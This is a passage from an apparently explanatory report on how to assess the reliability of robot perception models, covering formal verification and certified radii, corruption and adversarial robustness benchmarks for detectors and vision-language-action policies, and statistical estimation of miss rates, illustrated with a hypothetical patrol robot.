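| 0.50 | −0.80 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | −1.60 | −0.90 | −0.20 |

At 0.5, the linear bound also fails to prove that the answer is safe, although it still is. The engineer can then split the problem into cases by which neurons are active. With both active, a + b equals 2x₁, which is at most 1. With one active, it is also at most 1, and with neither, it is 0. The lead is at least 0.2 in all four cases, which proves the answer is safe. This technique, called branch and bound, gives exact results if it runs to the end, but each undecided neuron can double the number of cases.

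At 0.7, the change x₁ = 0.7, x₂ = 0 reduces the lead to −0.2, so a verifier can disprove the property with this counterexample.

The true radius of the little network is 0.6. Interval arithmetic certifies 0.3 and linear bounds certify 0.4, so the same model gets a higher score from a better tool. Two suppliers' certified radii are hard to compare unless the suppliers used similar tools with similar time limits.

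### Randomized smoothing

Linear bounds require access to every layer. Randomized smoothing needs only the classifier's answers, so it also works for networks that are too large for the line-by-line method. The engineer adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each and takes the most common answer. Cohen and colleagues gave the standard formula for the L2 radius of this vote in 2019:

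radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the top answer, and p_B is an upper bound on the probability that it gets the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Because 1 − p_A is always a valid value for p_B, the engineer can also use the simpler formula σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, this gives 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

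In the worst case for the defender, a flat boundary separates the two answers. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the image lies 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary. An attacker would have to move it that far before half the copies fell on the other side.

A radius of 0.58 allows only a small change to an image. If the change is spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, each value shifts by 0.38 of one brightness level. The same change concentrated in a single pixel shifts each of its three colour values by about 86 levels.

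The engineer has to estimate p_A by counting votes, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer and the engineer accepts a 0.1% risk of error, p_A is at least 0.993 and the radius is 0.62. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius would be 0.95. Even with only 1,000 copies, the patrol robot would need to run its model 10,000 times a second to certify every camera frame. The guarantee also applies only to the vote, so it doesn't cover a robot that runs the model once on each clean image.

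A detector has to report where an object is as well as what it is. *LipSSD* (2026) describes a variant called median smoothing, which gives L2 guarantees for both the object's class and the coordinates of the box around it. Median smoothing takes the median position of each box edge over the noisy copies. If an attacker's change is as large as one standard deviation of the noise, the new median still lies between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the original positions.

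### What verifiers could prove in 2026

An annual contest provides the best comparison of these tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the results of 13 tools on problems that each consist of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for an incorrect answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

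This 94% is a poor guide to robots' models. Nearly a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The results of α,β-CROWN on problems closer to robotics, and on larger image models, vary much more:

| Task | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
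| Steering an aircraft on a taxiway from images | 203,000 | 900 s on average | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Recognizing indoor objects as a camera moves | 0.5–7.4 million | 210 s on average | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Detecting objects in 52 × 52 images | (cut-down YOLOv2) | 300 s on average | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Recognizing traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying small photographs, vision transformers | about 70,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
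| Classifying full-size photographs, VGG16 | 138 million | 1,200 s on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The original proofs for the collision-avoidance networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 problems within the time limit, and α,β-CROWN takes about two seconds on many of them. Because these networks have just five inputs, a proof can cover a range of flight situations rather than a small region around one recorded case.

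The number of parameters in a network is a weak predictor of how hard it is to verify. All 18 VGG16 proofs succeeded, but some of those problems let the attacker change only one pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet 77 of their problems remained undecided because these networks use more complicated operations.

The strong indoor-camera results apply only to tiny camera movements, with shifts of around a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of around 0.00025 degrees. A patrol robot at walking pace travels about 14 centimetres between frames, roughly 14,000 times the permitted shift. In the object-detection problems, a proof shows that at least one box still detects the original object with enough confidence. It doesn't rule out additional boxes around people who aren't there, which could make a robot brake unnecessarily.

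High accuracy on ordinary images is not evidence of a large certified radius. Two of the three traffic-sign networks classify more than 95% of German test signs correctly, but α,β-CROWN could not prove a single property for any of the three.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) covers more realistic camera movements, of up to five degrees or one metre. For a basic classifier of small photographs, the verifier proved 69% of cases when the camera rolled, but only 10% when it tilted up or down and 7% when it turned sideways. For a traffic-sign network, it proved no cases under any of the six kinds of movement. For a wider photograph classifier, 50 of the sideways-turning cases ran out of time, so the low figure there is partly due to the verifier's limits.

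Work on control policies has a different gap, between the learned models used in the proofs and the real aircraft. In the taxiing problems, the steering network takes its images from a second network, which generates them from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings. A proof therefore covers only the generated images, and an engineer still has to show that the real camera's images resemble them. In another set of problems, on the stability of a small drone's controller, the tool proved 68 of 80 properties and disproved the other 12, but the drone's motion was a learned approximation in two dimensions.

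Exact proofs remain infeasible for larger perception models. According to *LipSSD*, formal verification does not yet apply to large detectors and datasets. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) tested the verifiers α,β-CROWN and NNV on large networks that label every pixel of an image, and both ran out of memory. The paper instead offers a probabilistic guarantee, which scales better but leaves some chance of error.

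### Certified accuracy and faulty proofs

An engineer can score a whole model by attempting a proof for every image in a test set. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that Kaulen trained to be easier to certify. One classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% against changes of up to two brightness levels per value. A version trained to withstand eight levels scored 57.2% and 35.5% on the same two measures. An owner would have to decide whether protection against small changes to images is worth that many more mistakes on unaltered ones.

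Certified accuracy also depends on how much time the verifier is given. For a wider network with a certified accuracy of 60.3%, α,β-CROWN failed to finish on 14% of the test images, even with 1,000 seconds for each, and some of those images may be safe.

A proof can also be wrong if the tool has a fault. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) found errors in both the design and the code of earlier certifiers. In the 2026 contest, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect. One of these, SobolBox, sometimes infers from samples that a property holds, and its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Even α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

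False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the network. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the contest's winner. Those proofs may be correct, but the set excludes problems with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. The organizers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

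Many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but the robot's computer rounds at every step. Near a boundary, rounding can make the same network give different answers on different software, so the organizers check every counterexample with one fixed software version. If the patrol robot runs a compressed copy of its detector to save power, a proof for the original does not automatically apply to the copy.

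### What a certificate covers on patrol

Suppose an engineer takes 1,000 pictures from the car park and proves, for 900 of them, that no change of up to two brightness levels per pixel value alters the detector's output. Each proof covers one picture, one set of changes and one version of the detector, so the 900 proofs don't cover new pictures taken tonight or apply to the detector after retraining.

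Light fog might shift most of the pixels in a picture by 30 brightness levels, far outside the proven region. A picture of a man carrying a sheet of plasterboard is also far from any picture of the empty car park, however carefully the engineer chose the distance. If the detector wrongly outputs "nobody there" for a picture of a woman in a dark coat, a successful proof shows only that it gives the same wrong answer for every picture within the chosen distance of that one.

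An engineer could describe fog mathematically and try to prove that the detector withstands it. One set of contest problems does something similar for handwritten digits, using a second network to produce slanted versions of each digit. α,β-CROWN settled all 72 problems. A proof for fog would be useful only to the extent that the simulated fog matched real fog.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, describes how to choose, apply and manage formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. A robot's owner can reasonably ask the supplier for the exact model version, the test images, the distance measure, the maximum size of the permitted changes, the tool and its time limit, because a certified figure cannot be interpreted without them. The owner should also ask for separate counts of proved, disproved and undecided cases, since an undecided case may only need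 more computing time, while a disproved one comes with an input that makes the model fail.

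## Tests with attacks and degraded inputs

Engineers run controlled stress tests to find out how a model copes with disturbances such as fog, which change an image by more than the two brightness levels a proof might cover. They keep the model fixed, apply one disturbance at several strengths to the same inputs, and measure how much performance drops. For the patrol robot, an engineer could add thin, medium and dense simulated fog to recordings of 1,000 encounters and count the people the detector misses at each density. Since only the fog changes, any extra misses are due to it. Unlike a certified radius, the result covers only the versions of each recording that the engineer tested.

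The disturbance can be either input corruption, such as noise, blur, rain or a dirty lens, or an attack designed to make the model fail.

### Measuring the loss

Suppose the patrol robot's detector, which misses 2% of encounters in clear weather, misses 19% in fog. Its score for robustness to fog depends heavily on whether the score compares recall or miss rates. Recall falls from 98% to 81%, so the detector scores 83% if the score is its recall in fog divided by its recall in clear weather (81 ÷ 98). The miss rate rises more than ninefold, so the detector scores 11% if the score is its clear-weather miss rate divided by its miss rate in fog (2 ÷ 19).

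The choice of measure can also change which detector looks better. Suppose a cheaper detector misses 12% of encounters in clear weather and 24% in fog:

| Measure | Current detector | Cheaper detector |
|---|---|---|
| Misses in clear weather | 2% | 12% |
| Misses in fog | 19% | 24% |
| Recall lost | 17 points | 12 points |
| Share of recall kept | 83% | 86% |
| Growth in misses | 9.5 times | 2 times |

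The cheaper detector looks more robust on the last three measures, but it misses more people in both kinds of weather. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) describes a real case in which one vision model kept a larger share of its original success under some disturbances, but it had started much lower and could not drop as far.

Some corruptions are also harder than others, so a raw average mostly reflects which ones the tester chose. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) corrects for this by dividing a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older image classifier, on the same corruption:

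CE = Σₛ Eₛ(model) / Σₛ Eₛ(AlexNet)

Here Eₛ is the error rate at severity s, from 1 to 5. The mean corruption error (mCE) averages this ratio over 15 corruptions, and a value below 100% means the model did better than AlexNet. A variant, relative corruption error, first subtracts each model's error on clean images, so it measures only the errors added by corruption.

Suppose a reference detector for the patrol robot misses 10% of encounters in clear weather and 30% in fog. At this single severity, the current detector's corruption error is 19 ÷ 30, or 63%, and the cheaper one's is 80%. Their relative corruption errors are 85% and 60%, so the cheaper detector is worse on the first measure but better on the second.

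*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) uses a simpler ratio, the average performance under disturbance divided by performance on clean data. Subtracting this ratio from 1 gives the relative performance drop.

The usual measures for attacks are accuracy under attack, which is the share of all inputs that the model still gets right, and attack success rate, which is the share of initially correct answers that the attack makes wrong. If a model gets 950 of 1,000 images right and an attack makes 190 of those answers wrong, the accuracy under attack is 76% (760 of 1,000) and the attack success rate is 20% (190 of 950).

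### Corrupted camera and lidar data

The first of these benchmarks tested photo classifiers. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) found that relative corruption robustness had hardly changed between AlexNet and the later ResNet classifiers.

Researchers then applied the idea to driving. Many self-driving cars use lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested eight lidar detectors on 7,481 scenes with 25 corruptions at six severities, which made over 1.1 million examples. Earlier benchmarks had covered lidar and cameras separately, and *MultiCorrupt* (2024) introduced one for detectors that combine them.

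Benchmark designers choose the severity levels. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023), "light" noise adds 0.1% more points to the cloud, "moderate" adds 5% and "heavy" adds 50%. An average over the three levels weights them equally, regardless of how often each level of noise occurs on a road.

Recent studies still use much the same method as this early work. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) reports mCE for eight lidar corruptions, but its reference model is MinkowskiNet, so its figures aren't comparable with those based on AlexNet.

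Combining sensors helps with some corruptions much more than others. *MambaFusion* (2026) tested a camera-lidar detector on 20 corruptions of nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The detector kept at least 99% of its performance on clean data when parts of the lidar data were missing or subject to interference. In snow, which degrades both sensors, it scored 1.9 points below an earlier detector. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) found that all the models it tested lost much more accuracy with corrupted lidar than with corrupted cameras. This suggests that the models rely heavily on lidar, although there is no common scale for matching the severity of lidar fog and camera fog.

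*Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) corrupted all six cameras while leaving the lidar clean, then did the reverse, to separate the sensors' contributions. This is a good way to diagnose a model, but real fog affects both sensors at once. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) therefore simulated fog by altering the images and deleting lidar points according to their distance.

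Recent detectors can still fail badly under such conditions. In three example scenes from *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026), a camera-lidar detector found 1 of 15 cars in simulated snow, 5 of 19 in rain and 4 of 10 in fog. With an added step that repairs the sensor data, it found 8, 16 and 10. Example scenes are usually chosen to show a method working well, so the full test is better evidence. In that test, repairing only the camera data raised average precision, a 0–100 measure that combines missed objects and false detections, by 20 points in snow and rain and 16 in fog.

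An average over all objects can also hide poor results on the ones that matter most to a patrol robot. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested lidar detectors on a mixture of six corruptions at severity 4 of 5. Its method improved results for 11 of 12 combinations of dataset, detector and object class. In the remaining one, a detector's average precision on pedestrians under corruption fell from 4.19 to 3.87. The drop is small, but a detector with either score would be useless for avoiding people.

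Most of these tests use simulated weather. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) also uses DENSE, a dataset with about 12,000 samples from more than 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe and 1,500 from a fog chamber. Engineers can use such recordings to check whether a detector that works in simulated fog also works in real fog.

### Robot policies in altered scenes

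A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large learned policy that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot actions. Researchers often test VLAs on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from barely visible changes in the objects' starting positions. A policy can therefore score well by memorizing movements.

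Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, varied seven factors for ten models, all in simulation. These are the success rates, in percent, for five of them:

| Model | Original | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
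| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

Some of the disturbances that Fei and colleagues call modest were fairly large. For example, the team moved the camera up to twice as far from the scene, or shifted it around the scene by up to 75 degrees. A robot with a rigidly mounted camera might never experience such a change, although a technician who replaced the mount could cause a smaller one.

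OpenVLA-OFT seemed robust to reworded instructions because it made little use of the instructions. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction at all, its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they instead asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, because the model often continued with the original task.

Zhou and colleagues found the same with three models. The models made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters, and reached for an object that was no longer there. When objects changed position in one group of tasks, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, but π0.5, a newer VLA, still succeeded 38% of the time. The abstract's statement that performance collapses to 0.0% is therefore not true of every model and disturbance.

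By 2026, the best overall scores had risen considerably, but large weaknesses remained. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus for a policy that also predicts how the scene will change. The policy scored 96.2% with altered starting poses, but only 60.9% with altered cameras and 58.4% with altered layouts. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) came fourth of fourteen overall but scored only 9.8% when the camera moved. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six models and found average scores of 58% under camera changes and 60% under changes to the robot. The model with the best score on undisturbed tests fell to 74% under disturbance, and to 40% under camera changes.

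These totals also depend on the mix of tests. According to *DIVA* (2026), LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 variants, including 1,599 with camera changes and 1,076 with new backgrounds. Most of these models would have a higher total on a benchmark with more background variants and fewer camera variants.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, extended the tests to the robot's sense of its own position and to the execution of its commands. They ran seven policies in simulation with 22 disturbances at three severities. The policies' success rates fell from between 79% and 97% to between 40% and 63%. The last column below follows from the success rates of four of them:

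| Model | Undisturbed success | Disturbed success | Share of success kept | Growth in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 62.7% | 64.6% | 12.4 times |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% | 60.4% | 8.5 times |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | 52.3% | 10.1 times |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | 50.2% | 2.9 times |

Of the seven policies, π0.5 has the highest success rate under disturbance and UniVLA the lowest. A score based on growth in failures would rank UniVLA above π0.5, so a supplier needs to report the success rates with and without disturbance alongside any ratio.

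Averaging over severity levels can hide a sharp drop in performance. OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5% of its success rate under mild motion blur, 28.6% at the middle level and 2.2% under strong blur. TBD-VLA, another of the seven models, kept about 68% at all three levels. An operator who knows how much blur to expect should look at the result for that level instead of the average.

### Tests on real robots

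*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that simulation is only as good as its model of the world, while physical tests cover fewer scenarios. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) combines the two, with about 196,000 simulated episodes for six models and 200 trials on a real robot arm for two of them. The arm had a camera on its wrist and another watching from outside. Each figure below is the number of successes in ten real trials:

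| Task and model | Normal | Outside view black | Target hidden from outside camera | Another object in target's place | Outside view delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, π0.5 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Pick and place, LaWAM | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Move, π0.5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Move, LaWAM | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Ten trials are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, but a drop from ten successes to none is hard to attribute to chance. The delay affected π0.5 very differently in the two tasks, so a result for one model and one disturbance may not apply to another task.

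*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested real robots with a camera position absent from training. On a headphone stand task, its training method raised successes from 5 to 14 out of 30. The method succeeded in all 30 trials with a laptop lid, a larger object that needs less precise alignment.

### Attacks in the physical world

An attacker usually has to fool the patrol robot by changing something its camera sees, such as a sign or their own clothing, because they can't edit the camera images themselves. The change has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. A test that alters the digital image avoids these difficulties, so its attack success rate may not hold for a printed pattern.

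A pattern that works on the camera may still have little effect on the robot, which brakes if it detects the person in at least six of twelve frames. Suppose a jacket hides its wearer from the detector in 40% of frames. If the hidden frames are spread evenly, about five per encounter, the robot always brakes. If they are concentrated so that seven fall in the same encounter, the robot can miss the person in up to 69% of encounters. Evaluators therefore have to report the 40% figure together with a test of the complete robot that counts missed people and collisions.

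An intruder may be able to make a robot fail by rearranging ordinary objects, without using a special pattern. In the real trials of *LIBERO-VPro*, moving the target a short way and putting another object in its place cut successes from 36 of 40 to 1 of 40. This change required no knowledge of the network, and it affected the performance of the complete robot. The result is a rate of task failure, not of collisions. The effect depended much more on the position of objects than on their appearance. In simulation, five of the six models still succeeded more than 91% of the time with an extra object of the target's colour in the scene, but only 4% to 22% of the time with one in the target's usual place.

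### Weak and adaptive attacks

When an attack fails on an image, a different attack may still succeed. Suppose the detector gets 950 of 1,000 test images right. A quick attack changes 190 of those answers, which lowers accuracy to 76%, and a stronger attack changes 570 of the 950, which lowers it to 38%. If the two attacks together defeat 600 images, accuracy against the best possible attack is at most 35%, but a supplier who ran only the quick attack would report 76%. If a verifier also proves that no permitted change can alter the correct answers on 200 images, the true figure is between 20% and 35%.

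Some defences weaken an attack without making the model robust. Many attacks use the gradient to decide how to change each pixel, so Goodfellow's staircase function would stop them. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and designs the attack to defeat it, can compute the gradient as if the staircase were absent, as Weng and colleagues did for CLEVER.

Adaptive attacks, which are designed around a specific defence, became the standard test because they repeatedly broke defences that had withstood existing attacks. A real intruder can also adapt, so a score from a fixed set of old attacks is probably too high. The patrol robot's owner should ask whether the tester designed an attack for this particular detector, including any filter or alarm around it, and how much computing time the attack had.

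### Whether robustness carries over

A model may resist attacks but not fog, or fog but not attacks. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured performance under common disturbances and found that a defence that attackers had already bypassed still gave substantial protection against them. An engineer could reasonably keep such a defence to handle camera noise, but shouldn't rely on it to stop attacks.

*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) says that two corruptions overlap when models' robustness to one is correlated with their robustness to the other. The results published by Fei and colleagues allow a rough check for overlap in robot policies, by ranking their ten models by success under each disturbance and correlating the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The correlation is 0.82 between lighting and image noise and 0.79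 between lighting and camera changes, but only 0.09 between the arm's starting pose and either lighting or camera changes. These figures are approximate because there are only ten models and several are closely related, but they suggest that a model's success in poor lighting does little to predict its success from unfamiliar starting poses.

Success rates can also differ even when rankings are similar. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) found that UniVLA succeeded 88.8% of the time under their strongest lighting changes but 3.8% under their strongest camera changes. *RoboLab* (2026) found 90–100% success under lighting changes, but success often required the wrist camera to stay close to its usual position.

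Training on disturbed examples helps more with some disturbances than others. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations from varied scenes, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with altered starting poses. The rules of the 2018 photo benchmark barred developers from training on its test corruptions. Without such a rule, a model may score well because it has learned those particular disturbances, so its score is weaker evidence of how it will handle new ones.

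Disturbances can also occur together in real conditions. Fei and colleagues applied them to OpenVLA-OFT in pairs and found that the success rate was consistently lower than it would be if the two effects were independent. For example, if each disturbance alone left 80% of the original success rate, independent effects would together leave 64%.

Sawada and Kasahara tested six policies in simulation on 400 starting situations at each of three severities, using the same situations throughout. They applied six disturbances separately and then all at once. At medium severity, OpenVLA-OFT passed every separate test but failed the combined one in 13.5% of situations, and it failed at least one separate test but passed the combined one in another 13.75%. The overall pass rates therefore differed by only 0.25 percentage points, even though the outcome changed in 27.25% of situations. Under mild combined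 disturbances, three-quarters of VLA-JEPA's failures were in situations where it had passed every separate test.

Some of these changes are due to chance, because three of the policies choose actions partly at random. When Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests for those three, the shares of situations changing in each direction moved by less than three percentage points, so chance seems unlikely to explain the overall pattern. Changes in both directions can also occur with a single disturbance. In one set of 80 matched trials in *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), a small camera rotation turned four successes into failures and four failures into successes, leaving the success rate unchanged.

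The patrol robot's operator can't work out the detector's miss rate on a foggy night from separate tests in fog and in darkness. The detector may find a person in both tests but miss the same person when fog and darkness occur together, so the operator needs recordings of people on foggy nights.

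## Failure rates from repeated trials

An operator with recordings of people on foggy nights can count how many people the detector misses. Counting gives the most direct evidence of reliability because it estimates the failure probability itself rather than the model's tolerance of one kind of disturbance. But an estimate from a limited number of trials always has some error, and it often supports a much weaker claim than people expect.

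### How many encounters a claim needs

Suppose the patrol robot's detector gets through n encounters without missing anyone. If its true miss rate were p and the encounters were independent, the probability of such a clean run would be (1 − p)ⁿ. When this probability is 5% or less, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05 for n gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

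At 20 encounters per shift, the formula leads to these test lengths:

| Claimed limit on the miss rate | Encounters without a miss | Ten-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,498 |

For small p, n is roughly 3/p, so a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many encounters. One robot working nightly shifts would need about four years to complete the encounters in the last row.

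The 95% means that a detector with a miss rate of 2% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that this particular detector's miss rate is below 2%. The test also rejects many acceptable detectors. One that misses 1% of people, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 149 encounters without a miss.

An operator can allow for misses by running more trials. The 2% claim takes 149 encounters with no misses allowed and 236 with one allowed. With 20 misses in 1,000 encounters, the observed rate is 2% and the upper bound is about 2.9%, because at any higher rate there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing 20 or fewer misses.

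The operator has to set the number of trials and allowed misses before testing starts, because someone who restarts the count after every miss will eventually get 149 encounters in a row without a miss from almost any detector.

Testing alone is impractical for demonstrating very low failure rates. Demonstrating Sifakis's figure of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or more than three years for 10,000 robots running day and night. The 2020 study *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* also finds that relying on failure-free operation alone would take an infeasible amount of testing for autonomous vehicles, and it explores ways to combine such operation with other evidence.

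### What counts as one trial

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but consecutive video frames are not. At ten frames a second, a person who stands in front of the robot for 15 seconds provides 150 frames. If each frame counted as a trial, that would be enough to "prove" a miss rate below 2%, and fifty minutes of the same person would be enough for a rate below 0.01%. The operator would have learned only that the detector can detect this person in this coat and this light.

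In the earlier 50-shift example, with 600 misses in 12,000 frames, the 95% interval around the 5% miss rate would be about ±0.4 percentage points if the frames were independent. But 240 of those misses came from 20 people. If the other 360 all happened in different encounters, the correct interval is about ±0.9 points, and the 12,000 frames give only about as much precision as 2,400 independent ones.

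Encounters can also depend on each other. If the same 30 employees walk through the car park every night, 1,000 encounters with them are weak evidence of how the detector will handle visitors. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) similarly says that for claims about how a robot hand will handle unseen objects, the number of objects matters, not the number of attempts. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark for industrial robots, each job starts from the state left by earlier jobs, so the statistical unit has to be the whole run unless the analysis accounts for this dependence.

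*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a component that decides whether to let a vehicle proceed, and counts each decision, rather than each camera or lidar sample, as one trial. The paper concedes that successive decisions are still only approximately independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models the dependence explicitly by adding a second unknown, the probability of another failure immediately after a failure. This suits a detector that is likely to miss a person again after missing them once.

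### Weighting by the operational profile

Trials also have to occur in the same proportions as situations in actual use, or the operator has to correct for the difference. Suppose a test team records 500 encounters in clear weather and 500 in fog. The detector misses 10 people in clear weather (2%) and 95 in fog (19%), or 10.5% overall. If fog makes up only 5% of encounters at the site, the expected miss rate is:

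0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 19% = 2.85%

Fog accounts for one encounter in 20 but a third of the misses, so it can make sense to record extra encounters in fog. In a sample of 1,000 encounters with the site's natural mix, only about 50 would be in fog, and the 95% interval around the 19% miss rate in fog would be roughly ±11 points. With 500 fog encounters, it would be ±3.4 points. The team then has to weight the results to match the site's natural mix.

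If the team recorded no data in fog, weighting can't correct for the missing data. The miss rate in fog could be anything up to 100%, so the overall rate could be as high as 6.9%, even if the miss rate in clear weather is known to be exactly 2%.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

Two weather categories are a coarse description of everything a camera might see. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, divide the inputs much more finely, into small cells, and add up the cells' contributions:

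P(misclassification) = Σᵢ Opᵢ · λᵢ

Here Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the model gets an input from that cell wrong. The method has four steps:

1. Make the cells smaller than the shortest distance between examples of different classes, so that each cell should have a single correct answer.
2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell. The method spreads every recorded input into a small smooth hump and adds the humps together, a technique called kernel density estimation.
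3. Draw random inputs from each cell and count the share that the model gets wrong.
4. Multiply the two estimates for each cell, add the products, and carry their uncertainties through to the total.

Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this on points in a square, which they divided into 250 × 250 cells. Dong and colleagues, who extended the method, report that the classifier misclassified 1.80% of its test points. The average error over all cells was 0.30%. Weighting the cells by the operational profile raised the average to 0.49%, because the classifier made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also common.

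Dong and colleagues take the low average as a sign that the classifier is robust, but part of the gap may come from how the method treats cells with no recorded data. In those cells, it takes the model's own majority answer as correct. If the model is wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts all of the model's answers as right.

The stated uncertainty is also doubtful. The paper gives an upper bound of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate, and a variance of 0.000004. With that variance, the paper's own formula would give a bound of about 0.88%, so 0.000004 is probably the standard deviation. Both bounds are well below the 1.80% error on the test points.

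### Applying the cell method to robots

A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 values, too many to divide into cells. Dong and colleagues therefore train a second network, a variational autoencoder, to compress each image into a few numbers, from which they estimate the operational profile. They then test the model on slightly altered versions of a random sample of images and take a weighted average of the error rates.

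They applied this to two robots with YOLOv3 object detectors. One was a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognize six objects in a tank, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. They compressed each of its images to eight numbers and allowed every pixel value to change by up to 0.06. The other robot was a physical Jackal, a small wheeled robot, which had to recognize five kinds of traffic sign.

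For each robot, Dong and colleagues compared a normally trained detector with one trained on adversarial examples. As they sampled more images, the estimates stabilized and their variance shrank. Adversarial training lowered the underwater vehicle's estimated misclassification probability. On the Jackal, it reduced mean average precision on ordinary images from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that a loss this large can make the detector less reliable overall.

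The case study compares the weighted estimates with unweighted ones, but this comparison doesn't show whether either would match the robots' error rates on later missions. The study also covers only classification, not object position, detection timing or tracking. For the underwater vehicle, the team removed images with more than one kind of object to simplify the calculation.

The method rests on seven assumptions, most of which could fail in the car park:

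| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
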